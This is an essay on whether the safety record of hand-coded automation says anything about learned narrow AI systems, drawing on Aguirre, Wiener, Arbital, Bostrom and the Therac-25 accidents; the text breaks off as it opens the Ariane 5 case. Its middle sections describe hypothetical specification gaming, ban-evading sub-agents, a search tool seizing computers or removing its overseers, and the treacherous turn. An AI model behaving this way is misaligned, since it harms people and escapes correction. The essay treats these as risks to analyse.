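# Fixed behaviour in hand-coded automation and open-ended search in learned systems: does the past safety record carry over?

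## The question and the distinctions it needs

Most of the software that runs machines consists of rules that people wrote. A lift controller, for example, reads which buttons passengers have pressed, where the cabin is and whether the doors are open, and an engineer has specified what the motor and doors do next for every combination of these. A simplified lift with four floors and one button for each has 4 cabin positions, 2 door states and 16 combinations of pressed buttons. It can therefore meet 128 situations, and a table of its responses fits on a few sheets of paper. With twenty floors, the table has about 42 million rows, too many for a person to read, but a computer can still check each one. Such a controller is a **hand-coded system**, meaning software whose responses to inputs people wrote as explicit rules. It also has a **fixed repertoire**, meaning that its designers can list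 its behaviours, or check them exhaustively, before anyone uses it.

AlphaGo, by contrast, is a **learned system**, meaning that its responses were fitted by training on data and by trial and error, not written by its makers at the company DeepMind. It plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the developers introduced the program to thousands of expert games and then had it play thousands more against versions of itself, improving as it went. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of the program's creators as admitting that "we have no idea what moves it will come up with". In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. It is also a **superhuman narrow system**, better than any person at one bounded kind of task and useless at nearly everything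 else.

Whether the good behaviour of machines like the lift tells us anything about machines like AlphaGo is a matter of dispute. The argument that it tells us little goes like this:

1. Past narrow automation, from lifts to the scripted opponents in computer games, has caused no catastrophe.
2. One reason is that engineers could list what those systems would do.
3. Superhuman narrow systems lack that property.
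4. So the past record is weak evidence about the safety of superhuman narrow systems.

"Catastrophe" here means harm on the scale of a society, since hand-coded machines have certainly killed people. The conclusion concerns only evidence. Every superhuman narrow system could still be perfectly safe, but we would have to find that out by some means other than the past record. The dispute is over the **reference class**, the group of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new event. For example, an insurer's records on bicycles give some information about the risks of motorcycles, but perhaps not very much.

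The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which gives only one reason for the past safety record. There are other possible reasons: old automation was mostly weak, people usually stood near it with a switch, and its commands often controlled only a single motor. If those facts explain most of the record, and if they also hold for a new system, then the record keeps much of its value even though nobody can list what the new system will do.

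The closest thing to premises 2 and 3 in the literature is in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They start with a toaster, whose designer pictures the bread and the heating element and builds accordingly. They call this the domain of "locally preprogrammed, specifically envisioned behavior", and they observe that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, already fell outside it. Deep Blue's programmers could not have stored a reply to every position, because there are far too many. And a program that only repeated the moves its programmers thought good could play no better than they did, and they were not world champions. To build a player stronger than themselves, they had to give up predicting its particular moves, but they could still be justifiably confident that those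 moves would tend to lead to won games.

That strongly supports premise 3. It supports the conclusion less, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not find unpredictable moves alarming by themselves. They think the safety problems of a system confined to one domain are relatively easy to envisage, and their serious worry is about systems that would act across thousands of unforeseen contexts.

### What hangs on the answer

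Lawmakers who want to regulate AI must decide how strictly to treat powerful systems that do only one thing. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a detailed proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which distinguishes three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). According to Aguirre, only people now have all three to a high degree. He calls an artificial system that has all three at or above the level of the best human experts "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he wants governments to prohibit it.

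The scheme has five tiers. A system weak in all three properties faces no requirements. A system strong in one property faces none before training, though a regulator might ask for a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use) before its release. A system strong in two must be registered, have a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, and undergo independent audits. The developer of a system strong in all three would need approval before training, and then a safety case that guaranteed the bound. Any model that uses more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use, is banned until an international agreement lifts the ban. Liability also depends on the three properties. The developer of a system strong in all three would be liable for harm without proof of fault, while developers of weak, narrow or passive systems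 could claim a safe harbour under the ordinary rules.

Aguirre lists an auction-bidding bot and AlphaGo among the least problematic systems, the bot as autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo as capable but "narrow and very controllable". This judgement rests on a distinction between a system's *scope* (the domains it works in), its *behaviour* (the sorts of thing it does) and its *results* (its actual outputs), rather than on a clean accident record. Narrow AI resembles conventional software in that its scope and behaviour are predictable, though its results may not be. No person can foresee all the moves of a top chess program, since anyone who could would be able to beat it, but the program generally does nothing except play chess. Aguirre therefore accepts premise 3 for results and rejects it for scope and behaviour.

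Aguirre does not claim that narrowness is enough to make a system safe. A tool such as a chainsaw is not inherently safe, though it is also not inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is. An expert system for virology should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. Greatly increasing any one of the three properties also tends to increase the others.

The two examples also raise a difficulty when combined. In an interview that TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* summarises, Aguirre pointed to AlphaGo as a system that already shows significant autonomy in a narrow domain, which would seem to give it two strong properties and move it up a tier. The essay's definition probably keeps it where it is, because strong autonomy there means carrying out many-step tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world, and moves in a board game hardly qualify. Spending money does qualify,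 so a bidding bot that played auctions as well as AlphaGo plays Go would be strong in both autonomy and intelligence, and its developer would have to produce a safety case. Aguirre asks that a guarantee consist of a probability and a reason to believe it. A developer would likely cite decades of uneventful bidding software as that reason, and whether a regulator should accept it depends on the argument above.

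### Three meanings of "possible actions"

To say that engineers could list what a machine might do is ambiguous, and the argument changes a good deal with the reading.

On the narrowest reading, the list contains the commands the system can issue, called its **output set**. The lift can drive the motor up or down, stop it, and open or close the doors. AlphaGo's output set is longer but still short enough to write out by hand. A full-sized Go board has 361 points, and a player may also pass, so no turn offers more than 362 choices.

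A **policy** is the rule, written or learned, that picks an output in each situation. For the small lift, it is the table with 128 rows. No such table will ever exist for Go, because it would need a row for each possible board configuration, and Google DeepMind put the number of those at 10^170, more than the number of atoms in the known universe. Even if only two moves were available in each configuration, there would be 2^(10^170) different policies, a number with about 3 × 10^169 digits. AlphaGo's policy is written down in the sense that its program and numbers are stored in a file, but you can't look up a move in that file as you can look up an output in the lift table. The practical way to learn what AlphaGo does in a given position is to run it.

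Finally, a machine's effects in the world depend on its surroundings as much as on the machine itself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's toaster only heats whatever is in it, but if somebody puts cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire. The list of the toaster's commands and the rule that governs them are both complete, but the designer failed to picture the cloth. Similarly, "close the doors" is a harmless entry in a lift's table until an arm is in the way, and the consequences of a hundred-pound bid depend on who else is bidding.

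If "list what those systems would do" refers to outputs, premise 2 may be true, but premise 3 is false, because AlphaGo's outputs are as easy to list as the lift's. If it refers to effects, premise 2 is false, because nobody ever had a complete list of the effects lifts and toasters could have. Only the reading about policies distinguishes the old machines from the new. But effects are what harm people, so a defender of the argument must also show that the effects stayed tolerable because people knew the policy.

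AlphaGo is a difficult case for such a defender, because nobody can list its policy, yet it has been practically harmless. The public is protected because AlphaGo can output only Go moves, and those moves do nothing except place stones on a board. This protection does not weaken as the program gets stronger. Systems that output bids, prices or steering commands lack it, because even a small set of commands can have a very wide range of consequences.

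### Learning and search

Whether a system is hand-coded or learned does not determine whether its repertoire is fixed. Deep Blue, for example, was hand-coded but did not have a fixed repertoire. Explaining why requires a few more terms.

An **objective function** is a formula that gives each outcome a number so that a computer can rank them. It might be a score based on the pieces and their positions in a chess program, or profit in a bidding program. Designers choose it to represent what they want, but it may do so badly. Researchers use the term **specification gaming** when a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend.

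**Training** is the process that fits a learned system's responses. Most learned systems today are neural networks, mathematical structures whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Aguirre gives the example of image recognition. The network takes a picture as input and assigns a probability to each possible label. Its score depends on the probability it gave the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make that probability slightly higher next time. After a huge number of repetitions, the network labels pictures well, without anyone having written a rule about what a cat looks like.

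**Reinforcement learning** is training by trial and error. The system acts, the objective function scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make choices that led to good scores more likely. AlphaGo trained this way when it played against itself. Because no expert has to supply the right move, the method can produce moves that no expert would have suggested.

**Search** means generating many candidate actions, plans or programs and keeping those that score best on a stated measure. A chess program searches when it works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best prospects.

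The computer scientist Rich Sutton is the usual authority for treating search and learning as two things. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, calls them the two most important classes of technique for putting massive computation to use, and notes that the chess program of 1997 depended on massive, deep search while learning played no big role in it. Go needed both. A system can therefore have either one without the other:

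| | No search when it runs | Search when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| **People set the rules** | Thermostat: turns the heating on below a set temperature | Deep Blue: looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions largely by hand-tuned knowledge |
| **Training fitted the responses** | Image classifier: gives each picture a label in one pass through the network | AlphaGo: looks ahead with the help of trained networks |

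Deep Blue's place in the table needs some defence, because the program combined computing power with human chess knowledge. Sutton's account can leave the impression that computing power did everything, but the writer Michael Nielsen objects that Deep Blue was also a triumph of expert chess knowledge. IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Game One Against World Go Champion* reports that the chess programs of the period required endless fine-tuning by engineers who worked with chess masters. The hybrid design makes the case more instructive, because people put a great deal of their own knowledge into Deep Blue by hand and still could not predict its moves.

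Unlike the thermostat, AlphaGo combines learning with search. Google's *AlphaGo* describes a tree search combined with two deep networks, a "policy network" that selects the next move and a "value network" that predicts the winner. It reports that their training drew on 30 million moves by human experts. DeepMind's later AlphaZero used no expert games. Nielsen says it started with only the rules and no hand-engineered features.

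The image classifier does no search when it runs, and its outputs come from a fixed list of labels, but nobody can write down which label it will give to every possible picture. The search happened earlier, during training, which looks through possible settings of the weights for one that scores well. Each candidate was a whole policy, and the user receives the one that training selected. A learned system can thus lack a fixed repertoire either because training found a policy that nobody wrote or because the system searches for new actions each time it runs.

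The table also casts doubt on the clear division between past and present that the argument relies on. When people say that old automation was safe because its makers knew what it would do, they usually have in mind lifts, thermostats and scripted opponents, which belong in the first cell. But old automation also includes chess systems such as Deep Blue, whose behaviour nobody could list. A defender of premise 2 therefore cannot say these systems were harmless because their makers could list what they would do. The more obvious explanation is that they could only move chess pieces, and that explanation is little help in assessing a program that bids.

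## Theory: which behaviours can be listed in advance

### Counting without visiting every state

A computer that checks a million rows a second can check all 42 million rows of the twenty-floor lift's table in 42 seconds. But each extra floor more than doubles the table, because it adds a button that may or may not have been pressed. With 53 floors, the controller needs 60 yes/no variables, of which 53 are for the buttons, one is for the doors and six encode the position of the cabin. These have 2^60 combinations, or about 10^18, and the same computer would need some 36,500 years to check them all. If checking every row were the only way to know a machine's behaviour, we could not know how the lift in a tall office block would behave.

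Engineers get round this by proving things about many states at once. Suppose one of the lift's rules stops the motor whenever the doors are open. The rule doesn't depend on which buttons passengers have pressed, so a single proof that the cabin never moves with open doors covers all 2^53 combinations of buttons.

Model checking is the automatic version of this. A computer takes a formal description of a system and works out whether a stated property is true of it. Early model checkers kept the states in a list or table, and ran out of memory as systems grew. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, replaced the table with a formula that is true of exactly those states. They stored the formula as a binary decision diagram, which is a flow chart of yes/no questions in a fixed order. Their example is the formula "(a and b) or (c and d)". Seven of the 16 combinations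 of the four variables satisfy it, and the diagram needs four questions to pick them out. This saves little, but with thirty pairs of variables, more than 10^18 combinations satisfy the formula and the diagram needs only 60 questions.

To find out which states a controller can reach, the model checker starts with a formula for the initial states. It extends the formula to include every state the controller can reach from those in one step, and repeats this until it finds no new states. The process must end because there are only finitely many states. If the cabin doesn't move with open doors in any of the states found, the property holds. Burch and colleagues verified models with more than 10^20 states in this way, and engineers have since used model checking on aircraft software.

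The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the questions. If the diagram for the thirty pairs covers the first member of every pair before any of the second members, it needs about two billion questions instead of 60. Burch and colleagues accept that the number of states can still be too large for the method, which works best on systems with a regular structure. A proof also covers only the stated property of the system as described. If an engineer's description of a lift leaves out passengers' arms, a proof about the doors can be correct without showing that they won't close on an arm. Even so, a proof covers more than a test does. Clarke, McMillan and colleagues, in another paper called *Symbolic Model Checking*, point out that simulation can miss important events unless it is exhaustive, and that exhaustive simulation is impractical.

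Rice's theorem does not apply to controllers with finite memory, so it doesn't rule out listing their behaviours in advance. By this theorem, which Yampolskiy (2019) cites in *Unpredictability of AI*, no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. ("Non-trivial" means that some programs have the behaviour and others lack it.) The difficulty comes from programs with unlimited memory. If such a program hasn't printed a 7 after a million years, it may still print one later, since it can go on entering new states. A controller with 60 yes/no variables has at most 2^60 states, so a search through them must end. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs with unlimited memory. Clarke and Lerda, in *Model Checking*, describe how a technique first meant for finite-state systems was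 extended to some properties of unbounded ones.

Rice's theorem also does not separate hand-coded systems from learned ones. AlphaGo's networks take a board of fixed size and do a fixed amount of arithmetic on it, so they are as finite as the lift. Every real computer is finite, but a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2^(137 billion) states, far too many to list. In practice, the important difference is whether the states are regular enough for a short formula to describe them. The states of hand-written controllers often are, because a person had to write the controller as a manageable number of rules, whereas a network's weights are not subject to that constraint.

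### What the programmer put in

Long before model checkers existed, people argued about whether a machine could do anything its makers had not put into it. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we knew how to order it to do. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) traces how the physicist Douglas Hartree revived the remark in 1949. He disliked the phrase "electronic brain" and had already told readers of the *Times* that computers "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators.

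Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) paraphrases him as admitting that this happened when he had not calculated carefully enough, so the surprise was no credit to the machine. That admission weakens his reply as an argument that machines are creative, but it doesn't matter for safety, because an unforeseen action can hurt people whoever deserves the credit for it. Someone can know the rules of a system without knowing what follows from them. The rules of chess contain all the information needed to work out perfect play, but nobody has worked it out.

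Turing also thought that a machine without surprises would be a poor one. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes his remark that a very elaborate preprogrammed machine would reveal itself as a machine by repeating the same sort of mistake, and that one able to learn from experience would be much more impressive. An engineer responsible for a lift might well prefer the machine that repeats its mistakes, because they are easier to find and fix.

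The argument became one about safety in 1960, when Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. Wiener, a mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it, and he took much of his evidence from checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to features such as the pieces gained and their mobility, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine stops from time to time, calculates which weights would have corresponded best to wins in its past games, and continues playing with those weights.

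Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written such a program and reported that it could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than he could. He had given it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He had not specified how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad to have.

Wiener granted that the list of features was rigid. But people who had played against the machines found their tactics original and sometimes quite unforeseen, and he concluded that the programs' makers no longer had completely effective control over them. He also granted that we may sooner or later understand the behaviour of any machine we can build. But he worried that this understanding might come too late, because a machine can finish its task long before anybody understands how it did it. For example, the owner of a bottle factory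 run for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener's other example is a learning machine in charge of missiles. It would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but led to the nation's destruction.

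Wiener also considered whether earlier machines were the right reference class for new ones. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had warned that machines might come to control people, and many readers had dismissed him. Wiener answered that the machines of Butler's day involved only power, while the new ones involved a certain degree of thinking and communication, so what seemed obvious about machines a generation earlier could not be assumed of them. His argument is very close to the conclusion that past automation is weak evidence about superhuman narrow systems.

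Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. In the passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints, he wrote that a machine is "not a genie", that it has no will, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary" in that sentence. According to Samuel, the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives by following the programmer's rules.

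Samuel and Wiener could both be right, since they meant different things by "put in". Samuel had put the features, the learning procedure and the aim of winning into his program. He had not put in the moves in any sense that would have let him list them, because the program could beat him. His reply works against the idea that machines develop a will of their own, and Wiener invites that reply by comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves in the same article. But the reply is much less useful for predicting what a machine will do. A bad surprise would come from the "subsidiary intentions", since a machine can derive a step that its programmer would have forbidden if the programmer had thought of it.

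Samuel never changed his mind. In draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writing as showing an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified. Samuel was appealing to the past record, but he also noted in the same drafts that computers had turned out to be used mainly to store and process information. Two decades of uneventful data processing provide little evidence about what Wiener feared, which was learning machines in control of something dangerous.

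### What a person can hold in mind

Wiener excluded games like tic-tac-toe from his argument. A player can consider every possibility in such a game, so it has a complete theory, and a machine that follows the theory will never surprise anyone who knows it. Chess, war and business have no such theory. Yudkowsky later introduced terms for this difference on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote most of the articles on AI safety. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines a system as **cognitively uncontainable** if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use.

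When we can't list a system's behaviours in advance, the usual reason is that it is better than we are, as Deep Blue was at chess. But a perfect tic-tac-toe player is as good as any player can be, and we can still list what it might do, because people can play perfectly too. A system that is worse than us overall can also surprise us if it searches possibilities that people find hard to think about. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms are of this kind. If so, a system doesn't have to be superhuman to lack a fixed repertoire, and premise 3 of the argument covers more systems than it mentions.

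In the strong form of uncontainability, we would not recognise the winning strategy even if we saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century would understand cooling a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, but could study a sketch of an air conditioner without realising that it would work, because they would not know the necessary physics. A human reviewer might still catch a bad plan from a system that is uncontainable only in the weaker sense, but reviewing the plan doesn't help much in the strong case.

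Anyone who could foresee a chess program's moves could play as well as it does. Yampolskiy extends this familiar point into a short proof that no person can predict the exact actions of a system smarter than every person. The proof assumes that the system is smarter in general. It does not rule out useful predictions about the results of those actions, and Yampolskiy doesn't claim that it does.

The value of such predictions depends on the setting. A domain is **rich**, relative to us, if (1) its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and (2) we can't easily rule out any outcome from what we know of its workings. Chess as a set of rules meets the first condition but not the second. A novice can't predict a chess program's next move, but can be certain that it will be legal and will change only the position on the board. This is the logical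 basis of Aguirre's view that the scope of narrow systems is predictable even when their results are not.

In a real room, a chess player can also bribe the opponent with sweets, swap two pieces while nobody is looking, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The rules forbid most of this but don't prevent it. For the same reason, tic-tac-toe in a real room is a richer domain than Go on paper, even though Go has vastly more positions.

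A system that searches inside a model can choose only what the model contains. Arbital warns that every game and every computer is embedded in the extremely complicated real world, and gives the example of an imagined tic-tac-toe program that makes its transistors act as a radio, gets onto the Internet and pays a bystander to punch the opponent. This is very far-fetched for an ordinary chess program, whose search generates legal moves and scores the positions that follow. Bribery is never a candidate, however long the program runs. But when a system tests its candidates on real equipment, their scores depend on what physically happens, so the system can exploit anything the world allows. For example, artificial evolution has produced circuits that relied on physical effects their designers had not considered.

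### When the best option gets worse

A system that has behaved well for years may get more options when somebody connects it to new equipment or gives it a faster computer. Arbital's *Context disaster* gives a reason to doubt that it will go on behaving well, under the heading "more options, more problems".

Let U be the score that the system maximises, and let V be what people actually value, with V = 0 for not running the system at all. Call the narrow set of available policies Π₁ and the wider set, which contains everything in Π₁ and more, Π₂. Write best(Π) for the policy in Π with the highest U. The problem occurs when

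V(best(Π₁)) > 0 > V(best(Π₂)).

The policy with the highest score does good when the system chooses from a narrow range of policies, but does harm when the range is wider. Arbital's own version uses expected values because neither the programmers nor the system can be sure of the results.

Arbital illustrates the idea with an AI that is supposed to make people happy and whose score counts smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by doing its work well. Later it can administer heroin. With some invented numbers, the situation looks like this:

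| Policy | Score U | True value V | Available in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: do the work well | 5 | 4 | narrow and wide sets |
| b: tell jokes | 3 | 3 | narrow and wide sets |
| c: administer heroin | 9 | −10 | wide set only |

In the narrow set the system picks a, as people would have. U and V rank a and b in the same order, so testing on those two policies cannot reveal anything wrong with U. In the wide set the system picks c, although its objective and its method of choosing have not changed. Arbital compares relying on the earlier tests to drawing balls from one barrel and betting on the contents of another.

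U overstates V by 1 for a, 0 for b and 19 for c. A policy can get a high score because it is good or because U overstates its value, so picking the highest score tends to select large overestimates as well as good policies. The choice of c therefore isn't just bad luck. Arbital calls this tendency Goodhart's Curse, and it gets worse as the range of options widens.

The expected outcome also gets worse as search improves. Suppose c is available but hard to find, and the search finds it with probability p. The expected true value is then 4(1 − p) − 10p, or 4 − 14p. A weak search that finds c one time in ten gives 2.6. Once p passes 2/7, or about 29%, the expected value is negative and people would do better to switch the system off. An old system might therefore have had a clean record because its objective was sound, or because its search was too weak to expose the flaw, and we cannot tell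 which from the record alone.

Wider choice is not harmful in general. If the wide set also included a policy d with U = 10 and V = 9, perhaps a cure for some painful disease, the policy with the highest U would also have the highest V. The inequality describes a possible outcome. How often it occurs depends on how the errors in U are distributed among the new options, which is a question for experiments and case reports. Arbital is mostly about AI that becomes generally smarter than people, but the inequality does not require general intelligence. Wiener's bottle factory satisfies it with a single machine and a badly chosen target.

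Arbital distinguishes "more options, more problems" from a second danger, the "treacherous turn", in which a system foresees that its programmers would object and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. To do this, the system must understand its programmers fairly well. A chess or bidding program doesn't understand its programmers at all, so the first danger is more relevant to narrow systems.

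If c (heroin) is forbidden, the system may choose a similar drug with U = 8.9 and V = −9. The ban doesn't change the score, which still rewards producing smiles without making people's lives any better. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* gives another example, in which an agent that has to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because its score rises with the amount of water. When its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it stays within that limit while building other agents, which flood the workshop. Asking only for a full cauldron, with no credit for extra water, may not help either, because the agent may keep pouring to raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

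Arbital presents the failure of such patches as a hypothesis about advanced agents, and the cauldron agent, which can build more agents, is very different from any narrow system. Patching works in a small, closed domain. If there are only five bad options, five bans remove them all, and engineers have fixed many controllers this way. Bans fail in a rich domain, where similar bad options are practically endless.

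Instead of listing forbidden options, people can list permitted ones. This restricts the system to the narrow set again, as people in effect do when they write a fixed repertoire by hand. But it excludes d along with c, just as a list of approved moves would have kept Deep Blue from playing better than its programmers.

### Search inside a tool

Many programs recommend actions but don't carry them out. A route planner, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Defenders of "tool AI" point out that working out which action scores best and carrying it out are separate steps. An agent does both, while a tool only works out the best action and displays it.

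Bostrom argues in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that the separation becomes unreliable once the search is powerful enough. The user of such a tool states a criterion for success, and the software searches for a solution that satisfies it. One danger is that the solution meets the criterion but is not at all what the user meant, and the user carries it out. The other danger arises while the program is still running. A sophisticated search may have to plan its own work, including what to explore first and how to use its computing power. Its plan might come to include acquiring more computers or removing the people who could interrupt it, at which point the software is no longer much like a tool.

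The reply to Bostrom starts from existing search programs. A constraint solver is a program that takes a list of conditions, such as "no teacher is in two rooms at once", and looks for an arrangement that meets them all. You can pause it, inspect its state and predict exactly what it will do next, even if you have no idea what timetable it will produce. It searches only through timetables. Even if a plan to seize more computers somehow turned up in the search, the program could not carry it out, because it can only print a timetable.

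For narrow systems, I think this is a good answer to the second danger, and it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the result. Most of the protection comes from the limit on outputs. The transparency is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody can follow a billion steps of a search, even if each step is easy to follow alone. If a large trained network guides the search, even a single step is hard to interpret.

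The first danger remains because people do what tools suggest. A route planner doesn't drive any cars, but it can still send thousands of them down a narrow street past a school. The user is a safeguard only if they can recognise a bad suggestion and have time to do so. Much also depends on what the tool scores. If it scores plans by what they would achieve, a terrible plan may come out on top, but the search doesn't favour plans that sound attractive, so the user may well notice that the plan is terrible. If it scores messages by what happens after the user reads them, the search favours messages that persuade the user, even against their better judgement. Companies also face commercial pressure to let the tool act directly, because people are slower than software and bypassing them can save money.

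### From a bad option to actual harm

A search can cause harm through a bad option only if the option is among the system's possibilities, the search finds it, it scores well enough to be chosen, and something or somebody can carry it out. These four conditions are not necessarily independent. If they were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the harm would occur one time in sixteen.

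Better search is more likely to find a bad option, and the options it finds are more likely to have badly wrong scores. A designer who relies on the system to miss bad options or score them low therefore needs either a weak search or a very accurate objective. Improving the search does not by itself change whether a bad option exists or whether anyone can carry it out. Those depend mainly on the system's outputs and what they are connected to.

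The lift could harm passengers by running its motor while its doors are open. Passengers are protected from this because an engineer wrote a rule against it and nothing in the lift searches for a way around the rule. So the best version of premise 2 requires only that engineers wrote or checked the policy and that the machines did not search for alternatives to it, even if the engineers did not foresee every effect of their machines.

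A learned bidding program's policy has not been checked as the lift's was, and its outputs can do harm, unlike Deep Blue's. While its search is poor, it may never find the bids that would ruin its owner or wreck the market for others. As the search improves, avoiding those bids depends more and more on how well the profit figure it maximises reflects what its owner and the other people in the market can tolerate.

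## Accident investigations: how hand-coded automation has failed

Writing a machine's rules by hand is not enough to make it safe. Several hand-coded machines have killed people, and others have destroyed a rocket or cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. Investigators have traced some of these failures to individual lines of code. We can therefore ask of each failure whether anyone could have listed the harmful behaviour in advance, whether anyone had, and what limited the damage.

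### A radiation machine without its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, in late 1982. The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam. For deeper ones, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. Hospitals in the US and Canada installed eleven machines, which gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government regulators' files.

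Two of the accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986, the operator there typed "x" for X-rays when the patient's prescription was for electrons. This was a common slip, and she was quick at correcting it. She moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to an "e", went back to the bottom of the screen and turned on the beam. Meanwhile, the software did the following:

1. It stored her first entry as two bytes, one for the beam settings and one for the turntable.
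2. A routine read the first byte, chose the settings for X-rays and began to adjust the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. The routine was supposed to check for edits during this wait. But it stopped checking once it had set the first magnet, so it missed the change to "e".
4. Another routine read the second byte after the change and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

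The patient therefore received the strong beam without the equipment that should have been in its path. The program did not compare the beam settings with the turntable's position. He had been prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescription, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. She could not see or hear the patient because the video display was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. The patient died five months later. In April, the same fault gave another patient at the centre a fatal overdose.

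The centre had treated more than 500 patients with its machine over two years before these accidents. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first because it occurred only when someone edited the prescription very quickly, which an experienced operator in a hurry was more likely to do than a careful tester. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, had to practise before he could produce it at will.

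AECL had listed the harmful event in its 1983 safety analysis. The analysis was a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the events that could cause it. Leveson and Turner report that AECL gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10^-9 and selection of the wrong energy a probability of 10^-11. It justified neither number. It also left out programming errors, the most likely cause of the harmful event, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and apparently counted only hardware failures.

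The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had the same software fault but injured nobody, because protective circuits independent of the computer kept the beam from turning on. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started to use it, sometimes three times a week and then not again for months. After the Tyler accidents, he worked out that the students' odd ways of editing prescriptions were triggering the same bug. The software had been failing since the centre acquired the machine, but the only visible effects were the blown fuses and tripped breakers.

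AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25, but decided not to duplicate all of the protective hardware because the computer could do the monitoring. The Therac-20's safety record was due to its protective circuits, so anyone who used that record to judge the software would have wrongly thought the software safe. People can make the same mistake about a whole industry. Leveson and Turner quote a medical physicist who wrote that the excellent record of accelerators had reassured his profession, and that "perhaps, though, we have been spoiled by this success".

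A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While an operator prepared a treatment, the software ran a setup routine several hundred times and added 1 to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked that the equipment was in the right position, but only when the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, and the beam came on with no target in place. Leveson and Turner report that AECL corrected the fault by giving the counter a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

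A computer can easily check all 256 values of a counter. A model checker could probably have found this fault if somebody had given it a description of the routines and the requirement that the beam never come on with the equipment in the wrong position. The harmful behaviour could therefore have been listed in advance, although nobody had done so.

After Yakima, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would no longer rely on software corrections. One of its directors wrote that his staff could not possibly find every way the software might fail. AECL added a circuit that shuts off the beam after one dangerous pulse, whatever caused it. It also hired a consultant to inspect the code. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, the inspection found no faulty path through the functions that scan the beam and select its energy. But AECL had little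 confidence in this result because the code was so complex and the time so short, so it fitted interlocks independent of the computer for both functions.

This counts against premise 2, the claim that old automation was safe partly because engineers could list what it would do. People had written every line of the Therac-25's software, and the consultant could read all of it, but still could not establish with confidence by inspection what the machine would do. For the purposes of premise 2, a hand-coded system has a fixed repertoire only if someone can work out what that repertoire is.

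### A new rocket with old software

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance depended on two identical inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number too large for its format.

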